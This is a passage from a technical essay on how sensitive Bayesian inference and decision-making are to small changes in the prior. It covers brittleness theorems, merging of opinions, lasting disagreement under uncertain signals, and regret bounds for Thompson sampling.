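Wang and Gorodetsky derived their bounds for an agent that receives data in a stream and can rarely compute its posteriors exactly. The agent uses each posterior as the prior for the next update, so each approximation slightly changes the next prior, and later data can magnify that change.

An error made at one step reaches the final posterior multiplied by at most

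(product of the largest likelihoods of the later observations) / (joint probability of those observations, given the earlier ones)

and the total error is at most the sum of these contributions. Suppose that every step adds an error of 0.001 and that the largest likelihood of each new observation is twice its evidence. The bound doubles the old errors at each step, so it stands at 0.51 after nine steps and is above 1, hence useless, after ten.

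The joint probability in this formula comes from the exact posteriors, which the agent doesn't have. Wang and Gorodetsky therefore give a second version that uses the evidence under the approximate posteriors, which one can often estimate.

People who run such methods sometimes see the error fall as data come in. Wang and Gorodetsky acknowledge that their bounds can't explain this, because the multiplier is never below 1. They prove separately that an update doesn't increase the error if, roughly, the exact and approximate posteriors are similar on hypotheses that make the new observation probable, and differ mainly on hypotheses that explain it badly and have little weight in both.

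### What an agent expects before it sees the data

So far the data have been fixed. An agent that hasn't seen them yet can average over what it might see, using its own prior to weight the possibilities. Write P(h, d) for P(d | h) P(h), and sum over all hypotheses and all possible data:

Σ P(d) TV(P(· | d), Q(· | d)) = ½ Σ |P(h, d) − P(d) Q(h | d)|

≤ ½ Σ |P(h, d) − Q(h, d)| + ½ Σ |Q(d) − P(d)| Q(h | d)

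≤ TV(P, Q) + TV(P, Q) = 2 TV(P, Q)

The second line adds and subtracts Q(h, d) = Q(d) Q(h | d). Its first term equals TV(P, Q) because the two agents agree on the likelihoods. Its second term is the distance between their predictions of the data, which is at most TV(P, Q).

So the agent expects its posterior to be, on average, at most twice as far from the other agent's posterior as the priors were. It therefore gives a probability of at most 2/k to seeing data that magnify the distance by a factor of k or more, which is at most 1 in 500 for a thousandfold magnification. In the button example, A gives a probability of 1.9% to the light being on, and if the light is off, the distance falls to zero. The average distance after looking is therefore about 0.001, half of what it was before.

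This partly offsets the examples above, but it depends on the agent's own view of which data are improbable. If the agent's prior gives the true world weight w, the average distance in that world can be as high as 2 TV(P, Q)/w. For example, the agent who was certain that the coin is fair gave a run of twenty heads about one chance in a million, but the run is guaranteed if the coin has two heads.

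### Differences in ratio don't grow

Observing data can magnify a small total variation distance between two priors because changes to very small weights barely affect that distance, even when they change the odds by a large factor. After updating, two agents' posterior odds still differ by the same factor as their prior odds.

This also limits total variation. If two priors' weights differ by at most a factor of c, their odds differ by at most a factor of c². Any two distributions whose odds differ by at most that factor are within (c − 1)/(c + 1) of each other in total variation. Updating preserves the bound on odds, so the limit holds after any data. With c = 1.1, the distance stays below 0.05, even if the agents thought the data extremely improbable.

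A's and B's odds on the unsafe world differ by a factor of 1.22, so no observation can move their posteriors more than 0.051 apart. The warning light moved them almost exactly that far. Cvetković and Lie also give an upper bound for priors whose ratio is bounded, but it divides by the evidence, so the bound from the odds is much tighter when the evidence is small.

This condition is hard to meet because the agents must rule out exactly the same hypotheses and roughly agree on the weight of every hypothesis they keep, however obscure. The two agents in the opening example don't meet it, since only one of them gives the two-headed coin a weight of zero.

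### Brittleness

Agreement on likelihoods is an idealization, since a statistical model is usually only an approximation. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) reports alarming results for the case where the hypotheses themselves may be slightly wrong.

They consider someone who wants to estimate a feature of an unknown distribution, such as its mean, from repeated observations. This person has a model, which is a family of candidate distributions, and a prior over the candidates. The perturbation replaces each candidate with another distribution within total variation distance α of it. The person reads each observation only to finite precision.

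Owhadi and colleagues' first theorem makes one weak assumption, that every candidate gives very small intervals very little probability. Then for every α, however small, there is a precision beyond which some perturbed model gives a posterior estimate at least as high as the highest value the prior allowed, and another gives one at least as low as the lowest. This holds for any data and any number of observations. They call this extreme sensitivity brittleness.

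A simple example from their paper shows the mechanism. The aim is to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single observation at ½. In model a, a parameter θ, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1, determines each candidate distribution. Candidates with θ near 1 put most of their probability near 1, and those with θ near 0 put most of it near 0. Model b is the same, except that for every θ below 0.999 the density drops by a factor of a billion in a tiny gap around ½. Because the gap is so narrow, each candidate in b is very close to its counterpart in a.

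Before the observation, both models give an estimate of about ½. If the instrument is precise enough to place the observation inside the gap, the estimate stays at ½ under a but jumps to nearly 1 under b. The candidates in b with θ above 0.999 hold only 0.1% of the prior weight, and they also gave the observation a low probability. But every other candidate in b gave it a far lower one, so that 0.1% grows to about 99.9% of the posterior. The arithmetic is the same as for the contaminated posterior, and the data were again improbable, since b gives the observation about a millionth of the probability that a gives it. Under a mirror-image model, the estimate falls to nearly 0.

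The theorem doesn't contradict the bounds that divide by the evidence. As priors over distributions, a and b put 99.9% of their weight on different distributions, so their total variation distance is close to its maximum. They are close only in the sense that each distribution in one has a near neighbor in the other. Sprungk traces the brittleness to this choice of distance, which compares candidates by their predictions over all possible data and so leaves the probability of the observed data almost unconstrained. Stability returns if the likelihoods are required to be close on average over the prior for every possible observation, with a constant of 1 divided by the evidence.

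A second theorem concerns partly specified priors. Suppose a person specifies the distribution of finitely many features of the unknown distribution, such as its first few moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on), and leaves everything else open. Under weak conditions, the priors that fit this description again give posterior estimates across the whole possible range. Owhadi and colleagues give a formula for a single observation between 0 and 1. If the person specifies only that the mean is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, every such prior gives an initial estimate of ½. After one observation with a precision of one part in a million, some of them give an estimate above 0.9. If the person also specifies the distribution of the second moment, the formula requires a precision of a few parts in a hundred billion for the same result.

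### Objections and replies

An obvious complaint about model b is that nobody would have proposed it before seeing the observation at ½. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst prior always depends on the data in this kind of analysis, so accepting the complaint would mean rejecting all of robust Bayesian sensitivity analysis. They are right about the method, since Berger and Berliner also compute their ranges by placing the contamination wherever the data make it most effective.

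Still, the average-case bound shows how much the magnification depends on choosing b after seeing the data. The bound requires only that the joint distributions of hypotheses and data be close, and those of a and b are at most α apart. An agent with model a that fixes any particular b in advance therefore expects the two posteriors over θ to differ by at most 2α. The observation will probably fall where the two models nearly agree.

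Owhadi and Scovel later took up this problem in a guest post on a statistics blog, also titled *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. They describe an analysis of how much the distribution of posteriors changes as the number of observations grows, when the data are random rather than fixed. They still find instability. Suppose the true distribution lies some distance from every distribution in the prior's support. Mixing in a weight of ε on the truth moves the prior by at most ε, but it makes the posterior converge to the truth, which the original posterior can never reach. Constructing this example doesn't require seeing the data first.

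In the comments, the statistician Christian Hennig found such examples unremarkable. He argued that a prior shouldn't assign zero probability to a serious hypothesis and the region around it. Owhadi and Scovel agreed for cases where the range of parameters is bounded and the model contains the truth. But they replied that when the range is unbounded, some regions must have probability below any given ε, so a change of size ε can always reduce one region's probability to zero. They added that if the model is wrong, even a smooth, sensible-looking prior is unstable.

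 An agent usually can't tell whether the truth lies within its model.

Another complaint is that the neighborhoods include absurd models, since no one believes in a distribution with a microscopic gap exactly where the observation fell. Owhadi and colleagues concede that the worst priors can look unrealistic, but argue that these priors are "directions of instability", which become more numerous as data accumulate, and that excluding them has a drawback.

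To show the price, they estimate the probability that an unknown quantity between 0 and 1 is at least ¾, using all priors under which its mean is 3/8 on average. Before any data, the highest estimate that such a prior can give is ½. They then exclude strange models by requiring every candidate to give the data a probability within a factor k of some reference value. For very precise observations, the highest posterior estimate becomes

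1 / (1 + 1/k²)

With k = 1, every candidate gives the data the same probability, so the estimate stays at ½, but the agent cannot learn from the data. With k = 2 the highest estimate is 0.8, and with k = 10 it is 0.99. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, because two candidates can differ in likelihood by a factor of k², which turns even odds into odds of k² to 1. If the limit applies to each observation separately, the factors multiply. With a tolerance of 10% per observation, the highest estimate reaches 0.87 after ten observations and exceeds 0.9999 after fifty.

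Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness are antagonistic. The formula does show that any data that can move an agent's beliefs can also separate some pairs of priors. But the priors in this example share only one average and can otherwise differ in any way, so the example doesn't show that an agent who learns must be sensitive to small changes in a fully specified prior. Sprungk likewise notes that such a class of priors is generally quite different from a small neighborhood of one prior.

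Hennig suggested a milder restriction, allowing only smooth or single-peaked densities, which would rule out sudden gaps but still let the agent learn. Owhadi and Scovel answered that their results for random data do not depend on gaps, which left open whether smoothness would help when the data are fixed. But they accepted another commenter's proposal to divide the range of outcomes into coarse cells. This restores robustness if the cells are large enough, but the agent loses some ability to converge on the truth. For the same reason, they favor simpler models over highly detailed ones when information is limited.

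Their main practical concern is systems such as climate models, where each posterior becomes the next prior and a simulation only approximates it. They warn that a simulation can be accurate in total variation and still give unstable predictions. Wang and Gorodetsky's multiplier makes this warning more precise by showing that approximation errors seriously harm predictions only if later observations are much less probable than they were under the best hypothesis.

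## What the theorems on merging opinions guarantee

Two similar agents' beliefs can diverge for a while as they see the same data, but in the long run shared data usually make even very different agents' beliefs converge. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem about this in 1962. It guarantees that the predictions of two agents who watch the same events will converge, as long as the agents agree from the start about what is impossible. This convergence is called merging of opinions.

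An agent's prior over hypotheses implies a probability for every finite record of data. It also implies probabilities for events that depend on the whole infinite sequence, such as a coin landing heads forever. Let P and Q now stand for two agents' probabilities over infinite sequences, and d_t for the first t observations. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if Q gives probability zero to every event to which P gives probability zero. If so, then

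TV(P(· | d_t), Q(· | d_t)) → 0 as t → ∞, with Q-probability 1

The distance covers every event about the future, however remote. "With Q-probability 1" means that agent Q is certain in advance that its opinions and agent P's will converge. If absolute continuity also holds in the other direction, P is certain of this too, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains. If Q is instead the process that generates the data, P's predictions eventually become accurate.

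The proof follows the ratio of the probabilities that the two agents gave to the data so far:

Z_t = Q(d_t) / P(d_t)

The next observation x multiplies this ratio by Q(x | d_t)/P(x | d_t). Averaged with P's own probabilities, that factor is Σ Q(x | d_t) = 1, so P expects the ratio to stay where it is. Probability theorists call such a process a martingale, and a martingale that never goes below zero settles down to a limit with probability 1. Call the limit Z. Under absolute continuity, Z contains everything that distinguishes Q from P, and

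TV(P(· | d_t), Q(· | d_t)) = ½ E_P[ |Z/Z_t − 1| given d_t ]

The distance is therefore half the relative change that P still expects in the ratio. Once the ratio has settled, P expects hardly any further change, so the distance is small. If the agents still disagreed sharply about a future event, its outcome would move the ratio again.

### Why the agents must rule out the same things

In the earlier coin example, one agent is certain that the coin is fair, and the other gives a probability of 0.0001 to its having two heads. If the coin is fair, their opinions merge. If it has two heads, the second agent becomes sure that heads will come up forever, while the first gives this a probability of zero after any number of heads. The distance between their opinions then tends to 1. The theorem doesn't cover this case because only the first agent considers endless heads impossible. So a total variation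 distance of 0.0001 between two priors doesn't guarantee merging in every world.

Agreeing about which finite records are possible is not enough either. Suppose one agent is sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads on each toss, and another is sure that the chance is 60%. Both give every finite record a positive probability, but they will always disagree about the next toss. The first is certain that the long-run share of heads will be 50%, an event to which the second gives probability zero.

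Absolute continuity is also close to necessary. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, prove that if P gives every finite record positive probability and merges with Q, then Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to P. Suppose Q gives some event a positive probability α and P gives it zero. P still gives it zero after any data, while Q's probability for it, averaged over the data Q expects, stays at α. Agent Q therefore expects the distance between their probabilities to be at least α at every time.

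Pomatto and colleagues also show that the theorem needs countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a union of infinitely many separate events is the sum of their probabilities. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice don't require this rule. In their example, a process produces a 0 at step k with probability 1/2^k and a 1 otherwise. One agent is sure of this. A second agent gives it a probability of ½ and gives the other ½ to the process switching to zeros forever at some date, but gives each particular date a probability of zero. The two agents assign the same probability to every finite record, so however much data they see, the first remains certain that 1 will appear infinitely often and the second gives this a probability of ½. This can't happen with a prior that divides its weight over a list of hypotheses so that the individual weights add up to 1.

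### All future events or only the next few

Blackwell and Dubins's conclusion, which game theorists call strong merging, covers the entire future. Weak merging requires only that, for each fixed m, the agents' probabilities for the next m observations converge.

Suppose a coin is exactly fair, and an agent starts with a uniform prior over its probability of heads. This prior gives zero probability to a long-run share of exactly 50% heads, so the agent can't merge strongly with the truth. It does merge weakly. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, it correctly gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads. But the chance that between 49% and 51% of the next 10,000 tosses will be heads is about 95%, and the agent puts it at about 16%, because it is still unsure of the coin's bias, which is the same for every toss. More data will correct its answer for 10,000 tosses, but there will always be some longer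 run of tosses for which the agent is still badly wrong.

Two agents with different smooth priors over the coin's bias do merge strongly with each other. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, uses such a pair to distinguish learning the bias from merging. Merging means they come to agree on all questions about the future simultaneously, including whether more than half of the remaining tosses will be heads. They can still both be wrong about the distant future. After the 100 tosses above, for example, both could put the probability of a majority of heads in the remaining tosses at about 16%.

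An agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead needs only weak merging, because the value of its policy depends only on what happens in those steps. The same goes for an agent that discounts future rewards at a constant rate. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, everything more than 459 steps away contributes less than 1% of the total value. An agent that cares equally about all future times, or that looks further ahead as it gets older, has no such cutoff and needs strong merging. (All this concerns predictions under the policy that the agent is in fact following, since data that depend on actions bring further problems.)

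### A budget for prediction errors

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem gives no rate of convergence. A simpler argument limits the total error if the true environment h* has a positive prior weight w. The evidence P(d_t) is a sum over hypotheses, and one of its terms is w × P(d_t | h*), so

P(d_t | h*) / P(d_t) ≤ 1/w

for any data. Taking the logarithm and averaging over the data that h* produces gives the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much worse the agent's predictions are than the true probabilities. It is a sum of one term for each observation. If D_t is the relative entropy for the next observation after t steps, then

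Σ E[D_t] ≤ ln(1/w), summed over all time

The expected sum of D_t over all steps is at most ln(1/w), even if the agent runs forever. For w = 0.001, this bound is 6.9. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the agent's prediction and the true probabilities is at most √(D_t/2), so an error of 0.1 or more requires D_t to be at least 0.02. The expected number of steps with such an error is therefore at most 6.9/0.02, or about 345.

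The limit is easier to see in a deterministic environment with yes-or-no observations. Whenever the answer the agent thought more likely is wrong, the agent had given the correct answer a probability of at most ½, so the evidence P(d_t) falls by at least half. But P(d_t) can never fall below w, so with w = 0.001 the agent can make at most nine such mistakes.

The budget depends on the prior only through the logarithm of w, the weight of the true hypothesis, so even large changes in w affect it little. Halving w adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the budget. Contamination by ε leaves the true hypothesis with at least (1 − ε) of its former weight, so it adds at most −ln(1 − ε), which is about ε when ε is small. Deleting the true hypothesis removes the guarantee. The table shows these effects for a true hypothesis with an initial weight of 0.001.

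| Change to the prior | Total variation distance | Error budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 6.91 |
| Weight of the true hypothesis halved | 0.0005 | 7.60 |
| Contamination of 1% | at most 0.01 | at most 6.92 |
| True hypothesis deleted | 0.001 | none |

The contamination can be ten times as large a change as the deletion in total variation, yet it is almost free.

An agent whose prior gives the true hypothesis zero weight may still predict well for a long time if it has a close substitute. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the agent's nearest hypothesis is 60.1%, predicting with that hypothesis adds an error of about 0.000002 per toss. The total takes some 480,000 tosses to reach 1, but it never stops growing. The uniform prior over a coin's bias is an intermediate case, since it gives each exact bias zero weight but includes hypotheses arbitrarily close to it. Its total error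 after n tosses is at most ln(n + 1). This bound has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that the average error per toss goes to zero.

The bound limits the agent's total error but not when the errors occur, so good predictions so far are no sign that the agent has already made its errors. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.999 to the hypothesis that a machine always prints 1, and 0.001 to the hypothesis that it prints 1 a million times and then prints 0. If the second is true, the agent predicts perfectly for a million steps. At the next step it gives the true outcome a probability of 0.001, and its error on that step alone is 6.9, the most the bound allows in total.

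### Agreement in the end, disagreement at any given time

Merging is consistent with the earlier result that improbable data can magnify a tiny difference between priors. For any two priors that satisfy Blackwell and Dubins's condition, and for almost any data, there is a time after which the agents' disagreement stays below any chosen level. That time depends on the priors and the data, so at any given time there can still be a nearby prior whose agent disagrees strongly, and it can be a different prior each time.

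Suppose an agent who is certain that a coin is fair has watched twenty tosses come up in some irregular order. We can then construct a second prior that moves a probability of 0.0001 from the fair coin to the hypothesis that the coin produces exactly that order and then lands heads forever. After updating on the same tosses, an agent with the second prior gives this hypothesis a probability of 99% and is nearly certain that the next toss will be heads. If the coin is fair, the first tails will take two more tosses on average. It refutes the hypothesis and leaves the second agent with exactly the same beliefs as the first. But we can then construct a third prior, just as close to the original, that disagrees with it in the same way about the next toss. Each of these priors merges with the original, but no fixed number of tosses is enough for all of them to do so.

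If two priors agree on every hypothesis's weight to within a fixed factor, a common deadline does exist, because updating preserves the ratio between their odds. The agents in the button example have such priors. A's log-odds on the unsafe world start at −4.70 and B's at −4.50, on either side of the decision boundary at −4.60. Every observation shifts both by the same amount, so the gap stays at 0.20. Their probabilities merge only because both log-odds go to plus or minus infinity, where a gap of 0.20 makes almost no difference in probability.

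The gap does not affect the agents' choices when both are on the same side of the boundary. Suppose they watch a sensor that gives a warning 60% of the time in the unsafe world and 40% of the time in the safe one. Each warning adds 0.41 to both agents' log-odds, and each all-clear subtracts 0.41. A single reading of either kind puts both agents on the same side, so they choose differently only when they have seen equal numbers of warnings and all-clears. The probability of this is 48% after two readings, 20% after ten, and 1% after a hundred. The agents can therefore agree after one reading, disagree after the next, and agree again later. After a hundred readings in the safe world, their probabilities for the unsafe world typically differ by less than one in a million.

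### When the agents are unsure what the signals mean

Agents A and B in the button example agree about how reliable the sensor is. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, ask what happens without such agreement. Their model has two possible states and two signals, one matching each state. Two people watch the same endless stream of signals. In the standard model, everyone knows how often the signal matches the state, for example 75% of the time, so both people can learn the state from the long-run share of each signal.

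Acemoglu and colleagues object to how agents in the standard model treat surprises. If the share of a-signals settles at 60%, which should happen in neither state, the agents attribute the discrepancy to chance, however large the sample, and become certain of state A. Real people would begin to doubt the signals. For example, nuclear residue at three sites in a country suggests a secret weapons program, but residue at every site suggests that the measurements are wrong.

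In the main example, person 1 gives state A a probability of 1/3, and person 2 gives it 2/3. Each is almost sure how accurate the signals are but spreads a small probability ε evenly over all possible accuracies. Suppose ε is 0.01, person 1 favors accuracies within half a percentage point of 76%, and person 2 favors those within half a percentage point of 74%. Each person then assigns about 9,900 times as much probability density to an accuracy inside their favored interval as to one outside it.

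Suppose the share of a-signals settles at 76%. Person 1 considers this 9,900 times as probable in state A as in state B, and so becomes almost certain of A. Person 2 considers it outside the expected range in both states and equally improbable in each, and so concludes that the signals carry no information and stays at 2/3. The table gives the final probabilities for other long-run shares.

| Long-run share of a-signals | Person 1's probability of A | Person 2's probability of A | Difference |
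| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 76% | nearly 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 74% | 1/3 | nearly 1 | 2/3 |
| 50% | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 26% | 1/3 | nearly 0 | 1/3 |
| 24% | nearly 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The two agents' beliefs end up at least about 1/3 apart, whatever signals they see. Each agent is 99% sure of learning the state and 99% sure that the other won't. This disagreement remains even as ε, the widths of the intervals and the gap between them shrink toward zero, as long as the intervals don't overlap. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that every standard model has arbitrarily small perturbations of this kind.

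The Blackwell–Dubins theorem still holds here. Both people consider every long-run share possible, so they come to agree completely about future signals. But they continue to disagree about the state, which no signal reveals and which determines their payoffs. An economist judging a policy, for instance, wants to know what the policy will do, not what the next published estimate will be.

The disagreement can also change what people do. Acemoglu and colleagues consider an asset that pays 1 in state A and nothing in state B. Its owner gives A a probability of 1/3, and a buyer who sets the price gives it 2/3. In the standard model, the buyer pays 1/3 at once, for an expected profit of 1/3, because both will value the asset equally after the signals, leaving no profit. With a little uncertainty about the signals, the buyer expects to learn the state and expects the owner not to. Waiting and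 then paying 1/3 only in state A gives an expected profit of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the buyer waits.

These perturbations are small only in the sense that both people's beliefs about accuracy concentrate near the same value. In total variation, these beliefs are 0.99 apart, and their densities differ by a factor of 9,900. Owhadi and colleagues' brittleness results relied on the same weak notion of closeness. If two people's joint priors over states and accuracies agreed to within a factor of 1.1, no stream of signals could move their beliefs about the state more than 0.05 apart, even if neither person ever learned the state.

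Whether a small doubt about the signals' accuracy prevents agreement depends on how quickly large errors become improbable. Acemoglu and colleagues consider people who think that the accuracy equals their best guess plus random noise, and let the noise shrink. If the probability of large errors falls exponentially or faster, as with the bell curve, a share that one person expects also convinces the other, and agreement survives. If it falls only as a power of the error's size, disagreement remains however small the noise. Such heavy tails are natural for someone who is also unsure how large the noise is. With even prior odds and a density that falls as the inverse square of the error, the final difference is about 0.04 for best guesses of 80% and 70%, and about 0.26 for guesses of 90% and 60%. With bell-shaped noise of standard deviation 0.1, the 80% and 70% pair would end up at most about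 0.0003 apart if the share settled at either person's guess.

In the example, more a-signals can, oddly, make state A less probable. Acemoglu and colleagues also construct a version in which more a-signals never do this. Lasting disagreement still has a positive probability in that version, though no longer one close to 1.

They also show that people will agree closely for any given length of time before they drift apart, provided their uncertainty is small enough. When ε and the width of the intervals are both about 0.001, the expected disagreement first declines, then begins to grow rapidly after about 30 signals, and eventually approaches 5/9.

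### Does merging make priors harmless?

Critics of Bayesian statistics have long complained that its conclusions depend on a subjective prior, and merging is a standard reply. Vovk (2018), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, traces the idea to Bruno de Finetti in 1937 and Savage in 1954, and attributes its popularity to the element of objectivity it gives subjective probabilities. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, gives the optimistic reading that rational agents who are "not too opinionated" will agree if they share enough data. Economists have used the same reasoning to justify models in which everyone starts from a common prior.

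Skeptics reply that the condition assumes much of what the theorem is supposed to prove. Liang warns that the exception for parameters of prior probability zero is more serious than it looks. An agent who is certain that a quantity is 0 can never learn that it has another value, yet the theorem on learning holds trivially for this agent, because the agent considers every other value impossible. The theorems' guarantees are certain only according to some agent's own prior. Acemoglu and colleagues add that shared experience is a weaker foundation for common priors than economists have assumed.

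Vovk's results answer part of this objection, because they need no assumption about how the data arise. Two forecasters announce probabilities for each observation before it comes. A gambler bets against each of them at that forecaster's own odds, starting with a stake of 1 and never going into debt. The gamblers can bet so that each observation multiplies the product of their fortunes by 1/ρ², where

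ρ = Σ √(p(x) q(x)), summed over the possible observations x

and p and q are the two forecasts. If the forecasts agree, ρ is 1 and the product doesn't change. If one forecaster always gives heads 50% and the other 60%, the product grows by about 1% per toss, whatever the coin does. After a thousand tosses it is about 25,700, so at least one gambler has multiplied the stake by 160 or more. Two forecasters therefore can't disagree for long unless the data discredit at least one of them. This holds for every single sequence of data and after any finite number of observations, but it covers only predictions of the next observation, so it doesn't settle disputes about hidden states.

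Pomatto and colleagues show that merging also matters for testing experts. Their tester wants to expose ignorant experts without rejecting honest, informed ones. A test can do this if experts may announce only opinions that merge with every compatible opinion, and no strategy then protects an ignorant expert from every possible run of data. But if experts may announce any opinion that satisfies Savage's axioms, an ignorant expert can game every test that informed experts are likely to pass.

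The merging theorems answer the critics convincingly when agents are predicting observable events, rule out nothing relevant, and have time to learn. The critics are right about choices that depend on unobserved states and choices that an agent must make early. For example, A and B have only a 1% chance of treating the button differently after a hundred sensor readings, but if they have no readings, whether someone presses it depends on which of the two priors the agent has.

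## Repeated choices made before beliefs agree

Many choices are repeated. A news site picks an article for each visitor, and a doctor sets a dose for each cycle of treatment. An agent that chooses badly can do better next time, but it can't recover the reward it missed. Its prior matters most in the early rounds, but can affect its choices for much longer because the agent's beliefs also determine which data it collects.

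The standard model of this situation is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. An agent has K options, called arms, each of which gives random rewards with an unknown average. In each of H rounds, it plays one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the total lies between 0 and H. Regret is now the total shortfall compared with playing the best arm in every round. An agent that always plays the arm that looks best may never discover a better one, but each time it tries an arm it is unsure about, it may get less reward.

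A Bayes-optimal agent weighs these losses by planning through every possible sequence of future results, which is rarely feasible. A popular shortcut is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. In each round, the agent draws one hypothesis from its posterior and plays the arm that is best if that hypothesis is true. The probability that it plays an arm therefore equals the probability it currently assigns to that arm being best.

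### How regret depends on the weight of the truth

*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) bounds the regret of Thompson sampling in terms of w, the prior weight of the true hypothesis. With two arms and two hypotheses, the regret is at most proportional to √(H/w), and to √((1 − w)H) when w is close to 1. These upper bounds assume that no reward is more than a fixed factor more probable under one hypothesis than under the other.

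They also constructed problems in which the regret does grow at these rates. For small w, suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + Δ if the first hypothesis is true and ½ − Δ if the second is, while arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ under both. The first hypothesis is true, but the agent starts with little weight on it, so it seldom plays arm 1, and it learns nothing from arm 2. If Δ is 1/√(8wH), then on average at least about a twentieth of all the rounds pass before the agent either raises the true hypothesis's weight by half or runs out of rounds.

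For w near 1, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 half the time under both hypotheses, while arm 2 is slightly worse if the first hypothesis is true and slightly better if the second is. The agent now sometimes plays arm 2 by mistake. If the difference between the arms is small enough, the results are too noisy to rule out the false hypothesis, and its weight stays on average above a fifth of its initial value throughout.

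The constants in the lower and upper bounds are far apart (about 1/240 and more than 1,000 for small w), so the results determine how fast the worst-case regret grows but only loosely constrain its size.

Regret is much more sensitive to w than prediction is. Lowering w from 0.001 to 0.00001 moves the prior by only 0.00099 in total variation and adds 4.6 to ln(1/w), the budget for prediction errors, but it multiplies √(H/w) by ten. The two results are compatible because the error budget covers only the rewards the agent sees. While the agent plays arm 2 in the first problem, it predicts those rewards perfectly but loses Δ in every round.

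Liu and Li use a martingale to prove the upper bounds. Let w_t be the weight of the true hypothesis after t rounds. By Bayes' rule, 1/w_t equals 1/w times the ratio of the probability the agent gave to the rewards so far to their probability under the true hypothesis. As in the proof of the merging theorem, the expected value of this ratio stays constant whichever arms the agent plays, so the expected value of 1/w_t does too.

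Misleading data is therefore unlikely to remove nearly all of a true hypothesis's weight. If the weight falls from w to B or lower, 1/w_t rises to at least 1/B. The probability of this is at most B/w, since otherwise the average of 1/w_t would exceed 1/w. For example, a true hypothesis that starts at 10% has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 0.1%.

The proof for small w follows the weight until it either rises to 3w/2 or falls to B. Until then the agent draws the true hypothesis in at least a share B of the rounds, so it keeps learning, and the wait is at most proportional to 1/(BΔ²) rounds, where Δ is the gap between the two arms' average rewards. Each of these rounds costs at most Δ. If the weight falls to B, the agent may lose Δ in every remaining round. The expected regret in this stage is therefore at most

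constant/(BΔ) + (B/w) × ΔH

Setting B = √(w/H)/Δ makes both terms proportional to √(H/w). If the weight rises to 3w/2 instead, the same argument applies from there with a smaller bound, and the bounds for successive stages add up to a fixed multiple of the first.

Liu and Li's lower bounds also hold for longer lists of hypotheses, but it is an open question whether their upper bounds do. Liu and Li conjecture that no other algorithm has better worst-case rates. The martingale also requires the truth to be on the agent's list. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) shows that when it isn't, an agent using Thompson sampling with two arms can settle permanently on either of two opposite beliefs, or keep changing its beliefs forever.

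### Two nearby priors over H rounds

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compared two agents that use Thompson sampling in a world drawn from a prior P. One agent uses P as its prior, and the other uses P′, whose total variation distance from P is ε. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the agents' expected total rewards over H rounds differ by at most 2H²ε.

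The proof bounds the probability that the two agents make different choices. As long as they have seen the same history, their probabilities of playing each arm are no further apart than their posteriors. On average over the data that P predicts, those posteriors are at most 2ε apart, as before. Each round therefore adds at most 2ε to the probability that the agents have made different choices, so after H rounds that probability is at most 2Hε. If their choices do differ, their total rewards can differ by at most H. The argument is not specific to bandits, and Simchowitz and colleagues extend it to environments with hidden states.

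The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2H), because no difference can exceed H. Within that range it is tight up to a constant factor. The example that proves this has far more arms than rounds. One ordinary arm, chosen at random, gives a reward of almost 1, and the other ordinary arms give almost nothing. With probability ε, an additional special arm gives exactly 1 and is the best arm. Otherwise it gives a tiny reward whose exact size identifies the good ordinary arm.

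An agent with the correct prior plays the special arm with probability ε in each round, because that arm might be the best. Once it has played the special arm, it knows which arm is best and earns almost 1 per round from then on. The other agent's prior rules out the special arm as the best, so it never plays that arm and guesses among the ordinary arms without success. The expected difference in total reward is about εH²/2. For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the difference is 4.8, and the upper bound is 20.

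However, even with the correct prior, Thompson sampling earns only about 5 out of a possible 100 in this example, because it never plays an arm just for the information. A Bayes-optimal planner with either prior would play the special arm in the first round and earn about 99.

### Stable action probabilities

Simchowitz and colleagues use only one property of Thompson sampling in their proof, which they generalize by defining n-Monte Carlo algorithms. An algorithm is n-Monte Carlo if, for any two priors and any history, the total variation distance between its action probabilities under the two priors is at most n times the distance between the posteriors. Any algorithm that chooses using only n random draws from its posterior has this property. If two posteriors are δ apart, their draws can be paired so that each pair matches with probability 1 − δ, and all n pairs then match with probability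 at least 1 − nδ. Thompson sampling uses one draw, so n is 1. For other values of n, the bound becomes 2nH²ε.

An agent that computes expected values exactly and takes the best action may not be n-Monte Carlo for any n. In the button example, A presses and B doesn't, so the distance between their action probabilities is 1. The distance between their beliefs is only 0.002, so n must be at least 500. If two agents gave the unsafe world probabilities of 0.999% and 1.001%, n would have to be at least 50,000. The required n grows without limit as the two beliefs approach the decision boundary from opposite sides.

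Thompson sampling has no such jump. It would press the button with probability 99.1% under A's prior and 98.9% under B's. But this stability does not ensure small losses, because the probability of choosing an action depends only on how likely that action is to be best, not on how much is at stake. If the unsafe world had a probability of 10%, Thompson sampling would still press 90% of the time, with an expected loss of 8.1, while an exact maximizer would not press and would lose nothing.

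### Comparison with a Bayes-optimal planner

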